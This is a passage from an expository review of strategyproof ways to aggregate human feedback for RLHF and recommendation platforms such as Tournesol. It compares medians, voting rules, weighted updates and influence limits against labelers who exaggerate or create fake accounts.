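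A labeler gains by making a weak preference look certain. Suppose a labeler makes 100 comparisons and values the cautious answer 0.2 more than the alternative in each. Under the choice model, an honest labeler picks the cautious answer only 55% of the time and has about a 14% chance of picking it fewer than 50 times, which would give the estimate of their preference the wrong sign. A labeler who acts as if the difference were 3 picks it 95% of the time, so the estimate almost never has the wrong sign.

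Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration does no harm. A labeler has no reason to reverse the sign of any weight, and exaggerating a weight only makes its sign clearer. Their welfare guarantee is therefore the same for honest labelers and for labelers who exaggerate in this way. It bounds the shortfall from the best possible welfare by

C √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C k c √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

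where c measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of labelers. If a company hires ten times as many, each of them has to make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing, which is 1,000 times as many in total. The constants also depend strongly on how much labelers care about the answers. The error bound for each estimate includes a factor of about 5 if no answer is worth more than 1 to anybody, and about 150 if answers can be worth up to 5.

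The first term depends on the median of the reward vectors being close to their mean, because the mean determines social welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this by assuming that the vectors are drawn independently from a distribution that rarely produces extreme values. This assumption is not enough if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature the weight −1 and 40% give it the weight 4. The mean weight is 1, so the best policy sets the feature to 1, for an average value of 1. But the median is −1, so the method sets the feature to −1, for an average value of −1. More labelers in the same proportions would not help. The guarantee needs something like symmetry, because the median ignores how large the minority's weights are.

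### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues also reduce the problem to yes-or-no votes, but they do not need the features to form a box. The deployed model faces many queries, each a choice between two answers. Every participant has a reward vector, as before, and votes on each query for the answer they prefer. A fixed rule turns the votes into a probability of giving each answer. The rule can be a majority vote or a lottery, as long as an additional vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always decides the answer.

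Every such procedure is strategyproof. A participant's total benefit is a sum over queries, and they can influence the outcome of each query only through their vote on it. Voting for their preferred answer is best on every query, whatever the others do, and by reporting their reward vector honestly they cast all of these votes at once.

This requires one vote per query, whereas a model has a limited number of parameters and may not be able to follow each vote separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues get around this by looking at the model's overall effect. They define the impact of a model with parameters θ as

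ψ(θ) = average over queries of α (p − ½),

where α is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the model's probability of giving the first answer. Compared with choosing at random, participant n gains θₙ·ψ(θ) on average. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every participant, even if they answer some queries differently.

The possible vote results form a cube with one dimension for each query, and the possible impacts are the projection of this cube into the space of features, which need not be a box. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for every impact inside the projection, some setting of the parameters produces exactly that impact, and that models can come arbitrarily close to the impacts on its edge. A single model can therefore give every participant the benefit that the votes would have given them, to any desired accuracy.

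The example with two labelers has one query, the choice between a and b. Labeler 1 votes for b and labeler 2 for a. If the model copies a randomly drawn labeler, it gives each answer half the time, which is worth 0.625 to labeler 1 and 0.25 to labeler 2. Labeler 1 gains nothing by reporting (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), because both reports are votes for b. The total value is 0.875, compared with 1 if the model always gave a.

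Copying a randomly drawn participant is called random dictatorship. In the worst case, it loses almost all achievable welfare, even with only two answers per query. As with the median, this happens when a few people strongly want something that most people mildly oppose.

### When pooled labels act like votes

In ordinary RLHF, the company pools everybody's labels and fits one model to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the training queries have the same distribution as the queries after deployment, the pooled model has the same impact as drawing a labeler at random for each query and copying one of their labels. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, each label is a vote, and pooled training is strategyproof.

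When choices are noisy, labelers gain by exaggerating. In the table, both labelers supply the same number of labels comparing options a and b, and labeler 2 answers honestly, choosing option a 62% of the time.

| How labeler 1 answers | Probability that the model gives a | Expected value to labeler 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, choosing b 56% of the time | 53% | 0.617 |
| As if the vector were (1, −1), choosing b 68% of the time | 47% | 0.632 |
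| Always choosing b | 31% | 0.672 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler always gains more by exaggerating more, so no report is best. But labeler 1 prefers b, so always choosing it is hardly a lie in the everyday sense. If labeler 2 also always chooses their preferred answer, the model gives each answer half the time, the same result as a vote. Conscientious labelers whose choices reflect their doubts are most at risk, because they lose influence to labelers who always choose the same answer.

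How closely pooled training matches voting depends on the queries where a labeler values the two answers almost equally. For each labeler, let m be the smallest difference in value between the two answers to any query. The pooled model's impact differs from that of the vote by at most the average of e^(−m) over labelers, multiplied by the average length of α. If m is 5 for every labeler, e^(−m) is less than 1%, but if m is 0.5, it is about 61% and the bound is weak.

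These results do not contradict the manipulations that Kleine Buening and colleagues describe, because the companies in the two papers use the feedback differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a company that estimates each labeler's vector and always gives the answer with the highest total score. The results here apply to a model that mixes answers in a way that reflects the pooled labels, so they do not cover a company that fits a pooled reward model and then trains the language model to give only the highest-scoring answer.

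Pooled training can also reward lying when a prompt has more than two possible answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that the usual training objectives implicitly rank answers by the Borda count, a points system in which a labeler can hurt a strong rival to their favorite answer by choosing worse answers over it.

### When each rater cares about one prediction

The 1/k limit gets worse with every additional labeler. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, study a setting where the loss from requiring strategyproofness does not depend on the number of people. Each person reports one number, such as a score for an answer with known features, and wants the fitted model's prediction for that answer to be close to their true view. They give the real example of store managers at the clothing company Zara,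 who often inflated their requests for scarce, popular items, knowing that the requests fed into the company's demand forecasts.

The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of squared errors and rewards exaggeration, as the mean does. Huang and colleagues instead choose the coefficients β that minimize

Σ √τᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢ·β|,

where xᵢ contains the features, yᵢ is the report, and τᵢ is the leverage, a measure of how strongly the features allow the model to change this particular prediction. As with the median, a report above the prediction pulls it up with a fixed force, however high the report is. No coalition can gain by lying, and with d coefficients the squared error is at most d + 1 times the smallest possible. No deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee.

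With a single coefficient and no features, the rule is the ordinary median, and the guarantee is a factor of 2. For example, if 51 people report 0 and 50 report 1, the median is 0, with a total squared error of 50, compared with about 25 for the mean.

Randomization helps if people want to minimize their expected absolute error. The randomized rule draws about half as many people as there are coefficients, fits their reports exactly, and then fits everyone else's as closely as it can by least squares. With five coefficients, this lowers the guaranteed factor from 6 to 1.75. But if people want to minimize their expected squared error, no randomized strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor below d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients.

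These guarantees do not carry over to labelers who care about the whole model. Such a labeler might accept a worse prediction for one answer in exchange for better predictions elsewhere, a trade the proofs do not cover. Some evidence suggests that the choice of rule affects behavior in regression. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study by Perote and others in which people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof alternative.

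### Evidence from real preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues support their method with proofs and do not test it on real labelers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also rely on proofs for strategyproofness, but they measure the loss from requiring it on four sets of real choices: who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a self-driving car should spare in a trolley problem, and which of two language-model responses is better. The language-model data come from 2,387 annotators, and the food data come from only 19 people.

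The researchers fitted a reward vector to each person's choices and compared random dictatorship with the policy that maximizes total welfare. The third column of the table gives the average split between the two answers, calculated from the margins the researchers report. The last column shows how often the fitted vectors correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting.

| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average split of votes | Choices predicted correctly |
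|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83–17 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 80–20 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76–24 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 70–30 | 60.1% |

The loss from random dictatorship is larger when people disagree more, but none of these losses is close to the worst case. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the fitted vectors predicted choices only somewhat better than a coin flip.

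Part of the loss comes from the lottery. If everybody feels equally strongly and a query splits the participants 80–20, copying a random participant gives up 40% of the benefit of always following the majority. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof and might therefore lose less, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Their data cannot show whether strategyproof rules make people more honest, because the participants were not trying to steer a model trained by these rules.

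About 23% of the comparisons in the kidney data repeated a question that the same person had already answered, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of these. That is fairly close to the deterministic case, in which pooled labels act like votes. Labels used in RLHF may be less consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets tended to push ratings in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful. The result of a vote among these annotators would thus depend heavily on whom the company counted, even if none of them were strategic.

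## When raters' aims or the data break the median's guarantee

The proofs that the median is strategyproof assume that raters want the outcome close to their target. A labeler who gives feedback to the same company every week may care more about gaining long-run influence over its model. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study such labelers and conclude that the median does not ensure they report honestly.

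### Labelers who want weight

In Hao and Duan's model, N labelers give feedback over T rounds. In each round, a company shows them pairs of answers, and each labeler reports how likely the first answer in each pair is to be better. The company combines the reports, fine-tunes its model and releases it. Customers' reactions then reveal which answer was better, and the company can adjust each labeler's weight for the next round. Each labeler wants the largest possible total weight over all the rounds.

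If the company uses the median, only the labeler whose report is the median gets any weight. Suppose four of five labelers report 0.4 and the fifth believes the right number is 0.9. An honest report of 0.9 cannot be the median, so it gets no weight, while a report of 0.4 has the same chance as the others of being chosen. It is therefore an equilibrium for all the labelers to report the same number, since none of them can get more weight by changing only their own report. That number can be anything from 0 to 1, even one that nobody believes.

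Moulin's theorem still holds here because it concerns raters who care about the outcome. In the example, the median is 0.4 whether the fifth labeler reports 0.4 or 0.9, so a labeler who only wanted an outcome close to 0.9 would lose nothing by being honest. This labeler benefits from lying because they want credit for supplying the median. A company that paid annotators for agreeing with the consensus would create the same incentive.

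### Rewarding accurate labelers

Hao and Duan propose a weighted average in which labelers lose weight when they are wrong. If r is a labeler's report on a pair, and p is 1 if the first answer proved better and 0 otherwise, the update after each round is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average of (r − p)²),

where the average covers all the pairs in the round and α is a small positive number.

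Honest reporting maximizes a labeler's expected weight under this rule. If a labeler believes the first answer is better with probability q, a report of r has an expected squared error of (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r equals q. If q is 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12, and a labeler who always exaggerated this way would end with about a third of the weight of an honest labeler with the same beliefs.

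However, the proof covers only a labeler's own weight, while their influence depends on their share of the total weight. Suppose two labelers have equal weights, there is one pair per round, and α is 0.12. If one labeler reports 1 and the other believes 0.7, the second maximizes their expected share in the next round by reporting about 0.69, so they have a small incentive to lie.

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the best single labeler. They show that under the mean and the median, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round may not shrink toward zero. In their examples, one labeler is always right, but the combined report is far off in every round. This can happen even if everybody is honest, because the median doesn't give more weight to labelers who have been accurate.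 Under the weighted rule, regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2), so the average per round shrinks toward zero as T grows.

The shrinking can be slow. With five labelers, the bound on average regret is 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. Always reporting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, so the first bound is a very weak guarantee. At one round a week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years. The rule may do better than its bound. In a simulation with 100 labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, its average regret fell toward zero, while those of the mean and the median did not. But Hao and Duan generated the labelers' views and the correct answers at random, so the simulation did not test whether people would be honest.

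The rule also requires a correct answer that the company can observe later. Customers can show which summary they prefer, but their reactions do not determine how cautious a model should be when people sincerely disagree. Labelers who do care about the outcome can still manipulate a weighted average. In the last round they have no future weight to lose, so they can exaggerate as they would under the mean.

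### When each rater scores only a few items

So far, all the raters have scored the same answer. On a platform with millions of videos, each person can score only a few, and many videos get only one or two scores. A single rater then has a lot of power over the median. If a video has one score, that score is the median, and if two people have scored it 2 and 9, a third can set the median anywhere from 2 to 9.

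A large number of scores does not always help. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, consider an evenly split crowd in which one more rater tips the median from one side to the other. They propose to limit each rater's effect with a quadratically regularized median, the number z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|,

where the xᵢ are the reports and L is a positive number that the platform chooses. Each report still pulls with one unit of force, while the first term acts like a spring that pulls the outcome back to 0 with a force of z/L. One rater alone can stretch the spring only to L, and two who agree can stretch it to 2L. The table shows the results for L = 1, with ties in the ordinary median going to the number closest to 0.

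| Reports | Ordinary median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|
| One report of 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Two reports of 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Ten reports of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 reports of 0 and 50 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 reports of 0 and 51 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

Allouah and colleagues prove that adding or removing one rater moves the outcome by at most L, so F malicious raters who join can move it by at most F·L. A rater who changes an existing report can move the outcome by up to 2L, for example from −1 to 1 if nobody else has scored the video.

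The regularized median is also strategyproof for a single item. With n raters, it equals the ordinary median of their reports and n + 1 phantom votes, spaced 2L apart from −nL to nL, so it belongs to Moulin's family of phantom-vote rules. For one rater and L = 1, the phantoms are at −1 and 1, and a report of 10 gives 1. The rule is not unanimous, since two raters who both want 10 get 2 when L = 1. Because the rule pulls results toward zero, the platform has to choose a zero point that makes sense for a video it knows little about.

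### Putting raters on a common scale

Sparse scores cause a second problem. One rater's 6 may mean the same as another's 3, and if the two score different videos, the generous rater's videos get an unfair advantage. Allouah and colleagues designed an algorithm called Mehestan that rescales the raters before combining their scores:

1. Stretch or shrink each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1.
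2. Compare the gaps between items that two raters have both scored, and use these comparisons to adjust each rater's scale.
3. Compare the levels of the scores for shared items, and shift each rater's scores up or down accordingly.
4. Take the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

Steps 2 and 3 clip the comparisons to a range around their regularized median, then average them. This range widens as more raters take part.

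In an example from the paper, all raters have the same view of four items, but half skip the last item and the other half skip the first. The two groups also use different scales.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group's reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second group's reports | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First group after step 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
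| Second group after step 1 | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| First group after step 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Second group after step 3 | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After step 1, the groups still disagree about items 2 and 3, because each group's range starts at a different item. The gaps between these items already match, so step 2 changes nothing. Step 3 lowers the first group's scores and raises the second group's until the two sets match. The final scores have gaps in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, as in the shared view.

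Mehestan provably recovers a shared view like this one, provided that any two raters have scored some pair of items differently and that each item has enough scores. The guarantee requires 8/L scores per item, multiplied by the square of the ratio between the largest and the smallest gap in the shared view. Here the ratio is 4, so with L = 0.1, each item needs 1,280 scores for the guarantee to hold. A smaller L protects better against malicious raters but requires more scores.

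In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, Mehestan needed far fewer. When honest raters scored enough of the items, its results matched the true scores closely, while the ordinary median of the raw scores did not. When raters gave very few scores, stopping after step 1 and taking the median worked better, because too few raters had items in common.

Allouah and colleagues then added malicious raters, who scored every item and all submitted the same random scores, while honest raters scored only about 8% of the items. If 15 of the 150 raters are malicious, a typical item has 15 malicious scores and about 11 honest ones, so malicious scores are the majority on most items. Mehestan with L = 0.1 tolerated these attacks much better than Mehestan without a limit, where the attackers could distort the rescaling steps.

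These attackers did not choose their scores to promote a particular item, but a strategic rater could, because rescaling makes one item's score depend on reports about other items. Suppose a rater gives three videos 0, 5 and 10, which step 1 rescales to 0, 0.5 and 1, and a second rater has scored only the middle one of these. If the second rater's shift is the average of ten comparisons, the first rater can raise it by 0.05 by reporting 10 instead of 5 for the middle video (ignoring the clipping, and with the scales from step 2 unchanged). This raises all of the second rater's scores, including those for videos that the first rater has never scored. If the first rater wants one of those videos to do well, they therefore have a reason to overrate the shared one.

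So the last step is strategyproof when the adjusted scores are fixed, but the algorithm as a whole is not. Its limit on influence still holds. Allouah and colleagues prove that one rater's participation changes any item's final score by at most L, but they leave a full analysis of strategyproofness to later work.

### Tournesol

Tournesol is an open-source platform on which volunteers judge YouTube videos to help it recommend the best ones. Its browser extension lets people compare videos they have just watched. According to *Tournesol* (2021), the platform treats each quality criterion independently, just as the coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate independently.

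Its scoring pipeline, Solidago, uses several of the methods above. It first gives each contributor a voting right, which depends on how hard it is to create fake accounts at their email domain and on whether trusted contributors vouch for them. It then turns each contributor's comparisons into scores, puts these on a common scale with a version of Mehestan, and combines them into one score per video.

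The second step uses a generalized Bradley–Terry model, in which the expected strength of a comparison depends on the difference between two videos' scores. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to ordinary ratings by treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary video of neutral quality. A new comparison raises one video's lead over another exactly when it favors that video more strongly than the current scores predict. A stronger judgment shifts the scores further, so raters can gain influence by exaggerating, as they can under the mean, up to the end of the scale.

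Fageot and colleagues also limit the effect of each judgment. If judgments range from −1 to 1, the prior variance is 0.1 and the model uses no information about the videos' features, adding or removing one judgment moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most 0.4. A smaller prior variance lowers this limit but keeps the scores closer to zero. Because the limit applies to each judgment, somebody who submits 100 comparisons could have 100 times the effect. Mehestan's limit applies to all of a person's scores together.

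Combining ratings with comparisons can also help with missing data. In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues got more accurate results from using both than from using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most. Ratings covered many items using little of the budget, and comparisons then separated the best ones.

### When raters supply data

Tournesol originally used a different method, Licchavi, which Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, designed for users who supply data instead of a vector. Licchavi learns a personal model for each user and a global model for everybody. It chooses all of them together to minimize the misfit between each user's model and that user's data, plus a penalty for each difference z between a personal model and the global one:

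w Σⱼ √(δ² + zⱼ²).

Each user pulls parameter j of the global model with a force of w·zⱼ/√(δ² + zⱼ²), where zⱼ is the difference in parameter j, w sets the strength of the penalty, and δ shrinks as the user supplies more data. This force never exceeds w. In the researchers' experiment, w was 1 and δ was 10 divided by the square root of one plus the number of data points. At a difference of 1, a user with 24 data points therefore pulls with a force of about 0.45, and a user with 9,999 pulls with a force of about 0.995. As the amount of data grows, the penalty approaches the one that produces the coordinate-wise median. Earlier methods penalized the squared difference, which put no limit on a single user's pull.

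Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is strategyproof under two conditions. First, an honest user's answers to enough random questions must reveal their preferred model almost exactly. Second, the misfit must be a sum of separate terms, one for each parameter. Without the second condition, there is no limit on how much a user can gain by lying.

Suppose, for example, that there are two parameters, and the other users' data impose a penalty of 2a² + 2ab + 2b² for moving the global model from (0, 0) to (a, b). The middle term can arise when their data determine the sum of the parameters more precisely than each parameter. A strategic user with plenty of data wants (1, 0), and w is 1. If this user is honest, the global model is (0.25, 0), at a distance of 0.75 from the target. If the user instead supplies data that fit (0.4, −0.3), the global model moves there, at a distance of 0.67.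 Making the second parameter negative lowers the penalty for increasing the first. The middle term turns the user's menu from a box into a slanted parallelogram, so the honest outcome need not be the point nearest the target.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs avoids this problem by estimating each labeler's vector separately, but each labeler must then supply much more data. Licchavi lets users with little data draw on other users' data, which ties the parameters together.

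For quadratic penalties like the one in the example, Farhadkhani and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gain. In the example, this limit is about 12%, which the lie above achieves. For the same matrix, the geometric median's limit, called the skew, is about 15%. They prove that their limit never exceeds the skew, and conclude that the coordinate-wise approach is more strategyproof. But the same crowd generally produces different matrices under the two rules, so this doesn't quite compare the rules on the same raters. Farhadkhani and colleagues also leave a proof that large crowds behave like quadratic penalties to future work.

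The researchers tested Licchavi by fine-tuning a small language model on tweets by 100 users from the time of the 2016 US presidential election. Licchavi improved next-word prediction about as much as a method with squared penalties did, so limiting each user's influence had little effect on accuracy. The test did not include users who tried to manipulate the model.

### One person with many accounts

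These rules all limit how much any single report, account or judgment can influence the result, but one person can control many accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that Facebook reportedly removed 15 billion fake accounts within two years. They argue that learning systems should use only data that provably come from a known user.

Under the coordinate-wise median, a person with Euclidean preferences still does best to report their true target from every account. But each extra account can widen the range of results they can bring about, which gives them a reason to create more. Under the geometric median, a person with ten accounts has ten times the pull of a person with one, and can also gain by misreporting their target.

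How much the extra accounts shift the result depends on the other raters' scores. Suppose 100 honest raters score helpfulness and caution relative to a neutral point: 27 report (−2, 1), 27 report (−2, −1), 23 report (2, 1) and 23 report (2, −1). One person then reports the target (2, 0) from several accounts.

| Accounts | Helpfulness under the coordinate-wise median | Helpfulness under the geometric median |
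|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −0.68 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.60 |
| 5 | −2 | −0.23 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.21 |

The coordinate-wise median does not change until the fake accounts create a new majority, and then it jumps by four points. The geometric median moves with every fake account, by about 0.9 points in total. With many moderate raters, the coordinate-wise median would also move gradually. Neither rule can protect an outcome once fake accounts outnumber honest raters, which is easy to arrange for a video that few people have scored.

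The regularized median makes this attack harder, since with L = 1 it takes ten accounts to push an otherwise unscored video to 10. A platform can also limit one person's influence by giving unverified accounts less weight. Allouah and colleagues prove that their limit on influence then applies to the total weight, so ten accounts with a tenth of a vote each can together move the score by at most L. Solidago therefore assigns voting rights before it counts any scores. However, a person who obtains ten fully trusted accounts can still move the score by up to 10L.
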